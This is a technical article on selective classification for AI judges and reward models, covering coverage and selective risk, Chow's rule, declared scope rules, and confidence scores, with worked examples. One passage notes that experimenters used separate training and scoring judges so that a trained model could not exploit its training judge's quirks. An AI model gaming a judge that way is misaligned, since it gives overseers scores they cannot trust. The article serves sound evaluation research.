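# Selective classification for learned evaluators: limiting a judge to the cases where it is trusted, and reporting coverage with accuracy

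## What does it mean for a judge to abstain, and what is gained?

Selective classification is a machine learning technique that lets a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, abstain from answering. A rule decides which inputs get an answer, and the classifier abstains on the rest. Users get fewer answers, but if the rule works well, a smaller share of them are wrong. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1950s, mostly under the name "classification with a reject option". More recently, researchers have applied it to judges, or learned evaluators, which are trained models that grade the output of other systems. A judge's accuracy often varies with what it grades. It may grade short factual answers well and long proofs badly, and a single accuracy figure averages the two.

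### Judges and reference labels

A judge takes in some output, normally with the question that produced it, and returns a verdict, such as which of two responses is better or whether an answer is correct. Many judges are general-purpose language models prompted to give a grade or a preference. Others are fine-tuned for a single marking job. Reward models are also judges. Developers train them, usually on human comparisons, to give each response a number, which is then used to train another model.

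A judge's mistakes can end up in a trained model as well as in a published score. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a paper on getting language models to decline questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the reward during training and gpt-oss-20b scored the results. The experimenters used different models so that the trained system could not earn a good final score by exploiting the quirks of its training judge.

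Measuring how often a judge is right requires comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which come from people, a known answer or a measured outcome. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) do this for factual questions in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. The judge sees a question and a candidate answer and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the reference label records whether the candidate is correct. They computed that label in three ways: by exact match with the known answer, by word overlap above a cutoff, and by asking a second language model whether the two answers mean the same. The choice of method can affect the judge's measured accuracy, because exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording is unusual, and a judge that accepts the answer is then counted as mistaken.

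Preference tasks have no answer key. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used the human annotators' majority choice instead, so "accuracy" in their experiments means agreement with that majority.

Checks of this kind produce an average. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compared its judge with the majority of three annotators on 200 responses and found four disagreements, all in the same direction. That is a good result, but it does not show a user which verdicts in the next batch are wrong. Badshah and colleagues point out that judge failures are silent. A model may lack the facts about a recent event, or have them and still make a confident error, and nothing in the verdict marks the difference. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) treats as an open question whether automated judges can recognise that they lack a sufficient basis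 for a judgment.

(A warning about the word "abstain". The judge in *AgentAbstain* grades whether some other system abstained, and one of the three grades in the paper on declining questions likewise means "the model under test declined". Those are ordinary verdicts. A judge abstains only when it returns no verdict of its own.)

### The pair (f, g)

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write a selective classifier as a pair of functions. For a judge, f is the verdict function, which maps an input x to a verdict, and g is the selection function, which says whether the verdict goes out:

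(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "abstain" if g(x) = 0.

Any rule about which inputs the judge may evaluate (a scope rule) is a choice of g. It doesn't change the judge itself.

Two quantities describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the judge returns a verdict:

φ(g) = E[g(x)].

Selective risk is the error rate among the verdicts it returns. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the verdict differs from the reference label y, and 0 when they match. Then

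R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(g).

Selective accuracy is 1 − R(f, g). On a labelled sample all of this reduces to counting. Coverage is verdicts returned divided by items, and selective risk is wrong verdicts returned divided by verdicts returned. (Dividing the wrong verdicts by all items, declined ones included, gives the generalised risk.)

Selective risk is the average loss over only the cases that the selection function g accepts, so it means little unless coverage is reported with it. A judge that ruled on one easy item in a thousand and got it right would have a selective accuracy of 100% at 0.1% coverage.

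"Coverage" also has a second meaning in statistics, where the coverage of a confidence interval is how often such intervals contain the true value. Conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate labels instead of one, uses the word in this sense. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes sets that contain the true label with at least a chosen probability. Both senses can appear in the same paper, and Badshah and colleagues use both within a few pages. A judge that answered every question with the set "correct or incorrect" would have perfect coverage in the statistical sense, but its selective coverage would be zero because it would in effect have abstained every time.

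### A thousand verdicts

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and 801 of its verdicts match the reference labels. Its accuracy is 80.1%. Suppose also that the answers fall into two groups.

| Group | Items | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 700 | 651 | 49 | 93% |
| Second | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 801 | 199 | 80.1% |

The overall accuracy of 80.1% is not the judge's accuracy on either group, and on the second group the judge does no better than a coin flip. The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of items. If the next batch has 300 items of the first kind and 700 of the second, the same judge will score 62.9%. A judge that is right 80.1% of the time on every kind of item would have the same overall accuracy as this one, but it would gain nothing by abstaining on any particular kind.

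If the judge abstains on the 300 cases, coverage falls to 70% and selective accuracy rises to 93%. Abstaining removes 150 of the 199 errors. It also removes 150 correct verdicts, although nobody could have told them from the wrong ones by looking at the group. All of the gain comes from knowing where the judge's verdicts are reliable enough to use, since the judge itself is no better than before.

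Abstaining leaves 300 items without a verdict. Somebody has to mark them another way or do without, and whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much extra work or lost information that means.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right verdict has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of d, which represents whatever happens next, such as using a reviewer's time or leaving a hole in the data. For an input x, let p(x) be the probability that the best available verdict matches the reference label.

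Returning that verdict has an expected cost of 1 − p(x). Abstaining costs d for certain. So abstaining is cheaper exactly when 1 − p(x) > d, which is to say when

p(x) < 1 − d.

When the two sides are equal, either choice will do. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each item, so choosing the option with the smaller loss for each item minimises the total. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters.

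With an abstention penalty of d = 0.2, one error is as bad as five abstentions, so the judge should rule only when its best verdict has at least an 80% chance of being right. For yes-or-no verdicts, the more likely verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a judge with d above 0.5 would never abstain. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, therefore restrict d to values below 0.5.

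In the thousand-item example, if the group is all that anyone knows about an item, p(x) is 0.93 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Ruling on everything gives a total loss of 199. Abstaining on the second group gives a loss of 49 + 300d, which is lower whenever d is below 0.5; at d = 0.2 it is 109. If d is below 0.07, the judge should abstain on the first group as well, so there is no point in running it.

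Some errors may be worse than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give a rule for any table of losses in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*: find the verdict with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if that loss exceeds d, the loss for abstaining. Suppose the loss is 5 for passing a wrong answer, 1 for failing a right one, and 0.5 for abstaining. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected loss is 5(1 − q) for a pass and q for a fail. Because wrongly passing an answer is worse than wrongly failing one, the judge needs more confidence to pass an answer than to fail it. It should pass the answer only when q is above 0.9, fail it when q is below 0.5, and abstain in between.

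Often nobody can put a number on d, the cost of abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, where someone would have to set the relative costs of an error and of disengaging the autopilot. A user can instead fix the highest acceptable selective risk and ask for as much coverage as possible, or fix the coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Fixing the coverage suits a team whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of declined items a day. Franc and colleagues proved that, when the probabilities are known, these two formulations and the one that uses d all lead to the same kind of rule. The rule accepts inputs whose expected cost is below a cutoff, rejects those above it and, where necessary, accepts those exactly at the cutoff with some fixed probability. The formulations differ only in how they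 set the cutoff.

They can place it quite differently, though. With the same thousand items and a target selective risk of 10%, the first group alone has a risk of 7%, so the rule for maximum coverage can also accept some of the second group. It accepts each of those 300 items with probability 0.175, or about 52 of them, which raises coverage from 70% to about 75%. Each of the 52 extra verdicts is as likely to be wrong as right, but the target is still met because selective risk is an average over the covered subset. Chow's rule with d = 0.1 would have declined all 300, so a user who cares about individual verdicts has reason to be cautious about a rule that limits only the average risk.

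### The missing probabilities

The p(x) in Chow's rule is a true probability, the frequency with which the verdict would match the reference label over all inputs just like x. Chow's analysis assumed that the whole distribution of inputs and labels was known. In practice people substitute an estimate, so the proof no longer applies. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors.

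A language-model judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and a prompt can also ask it to state a confidence. Jung and colleagues tested both on GPT-4-turbo, a strong judge in 2024 but long since overtaken. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, it agreed with the human majority 72.4% of the time, and the probability it assigned to its own verdict was off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident. Under Chow's rule with d = 0.2, a judge abstains when the probability that its verdict is correct is below 0.8. It would therefore keep a verdict with a reported probability of 0.9, even if the true probability were 0.68 and it should have abstained.

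Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe, however, that the rule depends only on whether p(x) is above or below 1 − d, not on its exact value. With d = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method can work even if every confidence score is numerically wrong, as long as the scores put the inputs in roughly the right order. It uses labelled examples to choose the cutoff, and with enough of them, the cutoff can carry a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

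A score can also be calibrated without helping a judge decide when to abstain. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives no ranking for abstention. If a judge attached 0.801, its overall accuracy, to each of the thousand verdicts above, the score would be calibrated, but a threshold on it could only keep every verdict or drop every one.

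### From character readers to judges

The reject option began as an engineering problem. Chow was working at the Burroughs Corporation on recognising characters corrupted by worn printing or noise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), he derived the best system for a given set of costs and, as an alternative, the one with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. A second paper, in 1970, analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. For decades afterwards, most work on the subject added a reject mechanism to one learning method or another.

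El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification", named the risk-coverage trade-off, and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. Their main results concern an idealised case in which some classifier in the set under consideration labels everything correctly. A learner can then keep every classifier that fits the training data and answer only where all of them agree. It never errs, and if the set is finite, the share of inputs it declines shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. This can fail when the set is infinite. For linear classifiers, there are distributions on which a learner that guarantees zero error must decline every input. These guarantees do not carry over to judges, because their labels are noisy. El-Yaniv and Wiener also remark that the best selection function in their setting was not a threshold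 on a confidence score, although thresholds were already the usual practice, and this remark does carry over.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks. They treated the network as given and learned only g. Most people who use a judge are in the same position, since they can seldom retrain it. One of their networks sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 93.5% accuracy. With a target error of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong, about a seventh of its error rate on the full test set.

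Jung and colleagues applied the method to language-model judges, with smaller gains. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it judged every pair. A selective procedure that also used cheaper models exceeded 80% while returning verdicts on 79.1% of pairs. The procedure again abstained on about a fifth of cases, but its accuracy was much lower. This is probably due in part to the reference labels, since people disagree much more about which of two responses is better than about whether a photograph shows a frog. Where annotators split, no judge can reliably agree with most of them. The procedure's abstentions closely matched the pairs that people found subjective.

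### Two ways to write the rule

Nothing so far says how anyone would recognise the 300 bad items before seeing their labels. There are two broad ways.

One way to choose which cases the judge decides is to describe the input. If the 300 turn out to be long proofs and the 700 short factual answers, the rule can simply be "short factual answers only". A declared scope is a rule like this, written in terms of task, language, length or source and fixed before the final test. It needs no probability from the judge, because labelled examples give the error rate for each kind of input, and a user can compare that rate with d. Often a user can also apply the rule before running the judge. Its weakness is that it lets through every short factual answer, including the 49 the judge gets wrong.

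The other way is to set a threshold on a confidence score, which the user computes for each input, usually from the judge's own output. A threshold can separate good verdicts from bad ones within a single kind of input, but only as well as the score ranks them. Wrong verdicts with high confidence scores are still accepted.

A declared scope and a score threshold combine easily, with g(x) = 1 when x is in scope and its score is at or above the threshold, and g(x) = 0 otherwise. Suppose that adding a threshold makes the judge also abstain on 100 of the 700 short answers, including 30 of the 49 it got wrong. The judge then returns 600 verdicts, 19 of them wrong, so coverage drops from 70% to 60% and selective risk from 7% to about 3.2%. The threshold also removes 70 correct verdicts, so by Chow's arithmetic it is worth adding only if an abstention is less than 0.3 times as bad as an error.

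## How can the inputs a judge is trusted on be described in advance?

A declared scope is applied before the judge runs, so it can depend only on the question, the output to grade and any record that came with them, not on a reference label or a verdict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap judge that outputs only a decision with sixteen others. On ordinary preferences, and on factual claims with the evidence supplied, it came within three percentage points of the strongest, at 0.36% of the fee. It fell further behind when it had to check a derivation or resist an elaborately written wrong answer. A scope rule can exclude derivations, but not elaborate wrong answers, because applying it would require already knowing which answers are wrong.

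### Conditions that anyone can check

A condition is checkable if two people given the same input would agree on whether the input meets it. Writing such a condition takes more detail than it might seem.

| Condition | What the rule has to specify |
|---|---|
| Task type | The exact question put to the judge, down to the single criterion |
| Language | The tool that identifies the language, its version, and what to do with mixed-language items |
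| Length | The unit, the part of the input to count, and the limit |
| Subject | A closed list of subjects, with a guide to labelling them |
| Available evidence | Which field of the record must have something in it |
| System being judged | Names and versions, read from a log and not guessed from the text |

Subject is probably the hardest of these to define, since one person may file a question about vaccine prices under medicine and another under economics. If a second model assigns the subjects, its mistakes can make the scope rule include or exclude the wrong inputs.

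When trusted inputs are described by task type, the type often needs to be narrower than a whole dataset. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) had language models score five features of skin-lesion images. Every model passed their test on the colour features, but the models struggled with shape features, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric. Defining the scope as "skin lesions" would have included both kinds of feature.

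In experiments by Badshah and colleagues, the share of items a judge could cover depended on the evidence available to it and on the system being judged. They set a target error rate of 20% and had several judges mark answers from the model Qwen-8B. On two question sets that require extensive factual knowledge, the larger judges returned verdicts on more than 80% of items and the smallest on fewer than 15%. When the answers came from Llama-70B, a stronger model, the best judge returned verdicts on only 53% of items in one of those sets. Giving the judge retrieved documents increased coverage substantially, although it did not always make the judge more confident. A scope tested on one system's answers may therefore be too broad for a better system's.

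Another reason to record which system wrote the answer is that models tend to favour outputs from their own family. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for documenting evaluations in high-stakes fields, therefore advises choosing a judge from a different family than the model it grades.

### A complete example

Here is a rule for an imaginary judge that marks answers to factual questions. The judge returns a verdict only if all of these hold:

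1. The task is to mark one answer to one question as correct or incorrect.
2. A named version of a language identifier labels both question and answer as English.
3. The answer has 150 words or fewer, counting by spaces.
4. The record contains a known answer, which the judge can see.
5. The log shows that the answer came from one of the systems on an attached list.

Even then, the judge abstains if:

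- the answer includes code, a calculation or a proof;
- the question has more than one acceptable answer;
- the system that wrote the answer belongs to the judge's own model family;
- any field needed to check the conditions above is missing.

A script can check most of the rule's clauses. A person or another classifier has to decide whether a question has more than one acceptable answer, and the rule should specify which of them does so. Logging the clause that caused each abstention also helps. If the length limit excludes half of all items, for example, the team will want to check whether 150 words is the right limit.

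### Learning the rule from labelled verdicts

A team can choose the limit by guesswork, or it can fit the whole rule to examples on which it already knows whether the judge was right. Liu, Jin and Li (2026), in *VisualCoding*, give a worked case, although what they restrict is a set of programs that solve visual puzzles and not a judge. A language model writes a program for a family of puzzles, and a fitting procedure then decides when to accept the program's answer. Write s_i(g) = 1 if rule g accepts example i, and c_i = 1 if the answer to it is right. The procedure looks for the rule that does the following:

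maximise Σ s_i(g), subject to Σ s_i(g)·c_i / Σ s_i(g) ≥ τ and Σ s_i(g) ≥ n_min.

The objective is to maximize coverage while keeping selective accuracy (which Liu and colleagues call precision) at or above τ and accepting at least n_min examples.

Suppose a judge has marked 600 answers, with these results:

| | 150 words or fewer | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer on file | 190 of 200 right (95%) | 85 of 100 right (85%) |
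| No known answer | 120 of 150 right (80%) | 90 of 150 right (60%) |

Set the floors at 90% precision and 50 examples. Accepting everything gives 80.8% precision, which is too low, and accepting only the shorter answers gives 88.6%, which is still too low. Accepting every item with a known answer gives 91.7% on 300 items. Adding the length limit raises precision to 95% but leaves only 200 items, so the procedure picks "known answer on file", with coverage of 50%. That rule lets in the 100 longer answers, on which the judge is right only 85% of the time, because the floor applies to the average. With a floor of 93%, the procedure would choose both conditions and coverage would fall to 33%. If four of the answers were in Welsh and the judge got all four right, "Welsh only" would have perfect precision, but it would fail the floor on examples. (How many examples each group needs depends on the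 statistical guarantee that the user wants.)

Liu and colleagues limit each rule to two learned conditions. For a numeric feature, the procedure tries up to 30 cut-offs, in both directions, each halfway between neighbouring observed values. For a category, it tries "equal to" and "not equal to". When two rules tie on coverage, it picks the one with the larger gain over the fallback model, and then the one with fewer conditions. A program can also divide its inputs into routes, and the procedure fits a rule to each. If no rule for a route meets the floors, the whole route stays out of scope and its inputs go to the fallback model.

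Many of the features in these rules are diagnostics that the program produces while running, such as the strength of a repeating pattern, so the rule takes effect after the program has run and before anyone uses its answer. The same search would work with features known beforehand, such as length or subject, and would then produce a declared scope.

The search can easily find a rule that looks good by luck. The stricter of Liu and colleagues' two tiers requires at least 95% precision but only three examples per route. A program that is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of getting three in a row right. With five numeric features, the search could choose from up to 300 conditions and about 45,000 pairs of conditions, though many pairs would select the same examples. As a check, Liu and colleagues refit the rule with each training example left out in turn. They require 90% precision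 on the left-out examples, and the refitted rule must be identical at least 80% of the time. They caution that this is still no guarantee, because the program's design had already drawn on the same examples. Only fresh labelled data can remove the bias from choosing groups after seeing the results.

Fitting a scope helped in their experiments. When they developed the programs without it, average accuracy over three runs fell from 75.9% to 68.3% on one set of puzzles and from 46.6% to 42.0% on another.

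The looser tier accepts precision as low as 50%, provided the program does better than the model that would otherwise answer. This is close to the reasoning behind Chow's rule, in which the penalty for abstaining depends on what happens next. With the same programs and scope rules, the final check approved programs for 27 of 69 puzzle families when the fallback was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for 40 when it was the weaker Flash-Lite. With Flash-Lite as the fallback, average accuracy was 61.9% using the choices made for Pro and 68.6% using those made for Flash-Lite.

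### One judge or several?

If a judge is good at some subjects and bad at others, a team could train a separate judge for each subject instead of restricting the one it has. Both options need labelled examples from each subject. The team can use them to find the subjects where the judge is already accurate, and exclude the rest with a scope rule. Training on the examples instead may improve accuracy enough to keep some of those excluded subjects, but the team then has to test the new judges on fresh examples.

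A specialist judge can be built from a general one. *JudgePanel* (2026) observes that Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained for judging, does well on one benchmark for judges and poorly on another. It addresses this by training one general judge and then adapting it to each new field with 200 to 500 labelled examples, changing only a small number of parameters. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) took a judge trained on 2.5 million examples from many fields and trained it further on code. The resulting judge outperformed gpt-oss-20B, a general model, by 65% at evaluating the quality of test cases.

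*TinyJudge* (2026) uses an ensemble of very small specialists, some with only 0.6 billion parameters, to judge whether a response meets requirements that no program can verify. It beat its baselines by about 10% on average, but the specialists learned from the outputs of frontier models, so they also relied on a strong general judge. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) go further and use past ratings to specialise a prompted judge to a single test set. Their reason is that most evaluation reuses a few fixed test sets. This is sensible when the same questions recur, but it limits the judge's scope to that test set.

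### Approving a probe one concept at a time

A scope rule can also switch a judge on or off for a whole concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) study probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful. They wanted to use safety probes built for Qwen-7B on Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral.

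A probe responds to only some directions in a model's activations. For a set of probes V on an activation space H, the directions that no probe can detect form a subspace K(V), and the quotient H/K(V) keeps only the differences that some probe can detect. Lee and Kondor prove that if two sets of linear probes on two models compute the same family of concepts, their quotients are the same space in different coordinates. A change of coordinates can then convert a probe on one model into a probe on the other. Real models match only approximately, so some concepts transfer poorly.

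One rule is to deploy the probe for a concept only if a geometric score passes a preset cut-off. This sacrifices some aggregate performance to leave out concepts that look unsafe to transfer. The rule is useful because it needs no labels from the new model, for which labels are hard to get. But a good geometric match is only indirect evidence of accuracy, so anyone relying on the score would want to check at least a few concepts against reference labels.

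### Can the judge replace people on a whole task?

Before writing detailed conditions, a team may want to know whether the judge is usable on the task at all. Without an answer key, the only standard is human judgment, and people disagree, so an agreement rate of 70% might be poor on one task and as good as any person manages on another. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues therefore compares the judge with individual annotators. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

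The test leaves out one annotator, j, and uses the rest as the standard. For each item it measures how well the judge's label agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well j's label does. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as j, and ρ_h the share on which j does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. A t-test then checks whether

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε,

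where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person. If the result is statistically significant, the judge wins against j. The procedure repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The result depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 when the annotators were experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the judge agrees with the other annotators better than an expert does on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Then ρ_f is 0.85 and ρ_h is 0.90. With ε = 0.2 the judge wins comfortably (t = −3.0), even though the expert did better more often. With ε = 0.1 it does not win (t = −1.0). A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given what it saves, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as a person.

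Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all from 2024 or earlier, on ten datasets. GPT-4o won against every annotator on a set of climate articles and against none on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt.

A single result for a whole task can understate or overstate how well a judge does on particular criteria. With a plain prompt, no model passed on SummEval, a set of ratings of summaries, but most passed when tested only on coherence or only on relevance. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators on the skin-lesion images as a whole, even though the models had trouble with shape. Testing each criterion separately and including in the scope only those the judge passes is safer.

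*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people label different items. Eleven of its 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of earlier tests. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks how far agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by 10%, so if people's agreement is 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the panel that includes the judge must stay above 0.56. Even with newer models, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task.

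Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2, since below that there is hardly a shared standard for the judge to match. *MERCI Cards* lets a team set a similar minimum for each criterion in a rubric. When agreement is low, it has the team record whether they attribute this to unclear wording or to real disagreement among the experts. The team can rewrite an unclear criterion and test again, but a criterion on which experts really disagree probably belongs outside the scope. Omar and colleagues also point out that a judge can pass the test by matching the pool of annotators as a whole and still disagree with a smaller group within it.

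### Two precedents

For more than twenty years, chemical regulators have asked for declared scopes on models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) say that such a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". The reason given is that these models simplify, so they are reliable only for certain kinds of structure, physical property and mechanism.

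Experience showed that approving the model was not enough, so under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) an assessor also checks each prediction, including whether the substance falls within the model's domain. The assessor can mark a checklist item as "not documented" instead of failing it. The assessment holds for only one regulatory purpose, and an assessor should repeat it for another. Repeating the assessment for each purpose would also suit judges, since a judge accurate enough for spotting weak drafts may not be accurate enough for publishing scores.

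*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a simpler precedent in AI evaluation. It describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which includes 220 public tasks. A human expert takes over an hour to compare two pieces of work, so OpenAI trained an automated grader. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI offers the grader to the public but, because of its limitations, does not provide automated grades for some of the 220 tasks. Excluding particular tasks is about the easiest scope rule to check, but unlike a rule based on length or subject, it gives no guidance on new tasks.

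### Readable rules and confidence thresholds

A readable rule treats everything in a group alike. In the 600-item example, the rule "known answer on file" returns 25 wrong verdicts and declines 210 that would have been right. Adding conditions would help only if someone could describe what sets those items apart. A confidence threshold doesn't require such a description. On several of the benchmarks Li and colleagues used, most of the cheap judge's shortfall was in its low-confidence verdicts. They used a fixed rule that accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to the strongest judge. This kept 99% of the strongest judge's accuracy at a lower cost.

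A more elaborate learned rule does not always beat a simple threshold. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which of a small model's answers to pass to a larger one. A rule learned from validation data did no better, within the precision of the experiment, than passing on the answers with the lowest top probability. The test was weak, because the small model was more accurate than the larger one (92.7% against 87.5%) and the larger model could correct few of its answers.

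The main argument for readable rules is accountability. An auditor can check whether an input met the conditions without access to the judge. People whose work falls outside the scope can see why, and can argue that the rule should change. Under an "English only" rule, speakers of other languages know that the judge will not grade their work. A threshold might exclude most of the same work because the judge is less confident in other languages, and nobody would find out without breaking down the results by language. However, a readable rule is easier to exploit, since someone who wants to avoid the judge in the example above only has to write 151 words.

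A clear rule can also make a judge seem more reliable than it is. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines an evaluator that returns a verdict only if its declared rule for combining scores on separate criteria settles the comparison. For example, it abstains if one response is more accurate, the other is clearer, and the rule includes no trade-off between accuracy and clarity. Adding partial trade-offs let the evaluator decide more cases but raised its rate of disagreement with the people whose judgment it was meant to reproduce, even though every verdict followed the declared rule. An audit therefore has to compare a sample of verdicts with reference labels as well as check that the accepted inputs were in scope.

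## How well can a judge tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A confidence threshold works only as well as its score ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones. Some scores take a single call to the judge, and others take more than a hundred. The confidence stated by open models from 2024 was useless for this ranking, but the confidence stated by the best judges of 2026 is often good.

### Ranking and calibration

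AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0.5 on average.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from true probabilities. It groups verdicts with similar scores into bins and compares each bin's accuracy with its average score:

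ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a judge returns ten verdicts, seven of them right, and there are two ways to score them.

| | Higher-scoring five | Lower-scoring five | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.99 each, 5 right | 0.95 each, 2 right | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Score B | 0.80 each, 4 right | 0.60 each, 3 right | 0 | 0.62 |

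Pairing each of the seven correct verdicts with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. Under score A, the correct verdict scores higher in 15 pairs and ties in 6. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 18/21. Score A is badly overconfident about the five verdicts it ranks lowest, but a threshold of 0.97 keeps only the other five, which are all correct. Score B is perfectly calibrated, yet one of the five verdicts kept by a threshold of 0.7 is wrong.

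Someone with labelled examples can rescale a badly calibrated score, but a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not change AUROC. Rescaling can also make the probabilities worse. Li and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which sharpens or softens all of a judge's probabilities by one fitted factor, to JEV, the decision-only judge in their study. On new items, it improved the probabilities for factual claims but worsened them for both sets of preferences. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which tests whether a rescaling fitted on one task transfers to another, reports ranking, calibration and downstream risk separately.

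AUROC also has a weakness, because it covers the whole range of scores while a threshold keeps only the highest. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher AUROC than JEV (0.894 against 0.875). But among verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, GPT-6 Astra was wrong 3.5% of the time and JEV 2.1%. So you can't simply reuse one judge's threshold for another.

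### Label probability and stated confidence

The score that takes the least compute is the probability the judge assigns to its chosen verdict, c(x) = max p(y | x). Jung and colleagues found that with GPT-4-turbo, this probability had an AUROC of 0.642 on AlpacaEval and 0.731 on TL;DR, a set of summaries. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the AUROC on AlpacaEval was 0.457, which means that wrong verdicts scored higher than right ones slightly more often than the reverse.

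One can instead prompt the judge to state its confidence as a number. With GPT-4-turbo this did worse than label probability, at about 0.55 on both datasets. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested it with four open models from 2024 on three preference datasets, and all twelve AUROCs fell between 0.450 and 0.502. Yet the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the label probabilities. For Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.059 against 0.092 for label probability, but an AUROC of 0.485 against 0.752. Choosing by calibration alone would have favoured stated confidence here, even though it cannot support a threshold.

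### Simulated Annotators

When people disagree, a single confident answer may be a poor guide to what the majority prefers. Jung and colleagues' method, Simulated Annotators, imitates several people and checks whether they agree:

1. Take five annotators and five past preferences from each.
2. For each annotator, put that person's five examples in the prompt, ask the judge about the new pair, and record the probability of each verdict.
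3. Average the probabilities over the five prompts. The verdict with the highest average goes out, and that average is its confidence score.

With N annotators, the score is

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σ p(y | x, examples from annotator j).

On AlpacaEval with GPT-4-turbo, this cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Mistral-7B gained more: its ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.075 and its AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.632.

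Jung and colleagues also tested whether the imitation was responsible for these improvements. They kept the examples but assigned their labels at random. On AlpacaEval, the random labels still gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705, so about 85% of the improvement in calibration and nearly 80% of the improvement in ranking did not depend on information about real people. Averaging over several prompts probably accounts for much of that improvement. On TL;DR, the labels mattered more for ranking. Random labels gave an AUROC of 0.734, only slightly above that of label probability, while real labels gave 0.755. Using the majority's label in every example worked almost as well as using each individual's, which helps teams that never recorded who gave which label.

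### Judging both orders

Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. A judge with a strong habit of this kind can be very confident for a reason that has nothing to do with the responses. Bidirectional Preference Entropy, the score that Badshah and colleagues propose in *SCOPE*, deals with this by asking twice. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge prefers response A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it prefers A when A comes second. The score averages them and takes the entropy, a measure of how evenly split the average is:

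p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

s(x) = −[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)].

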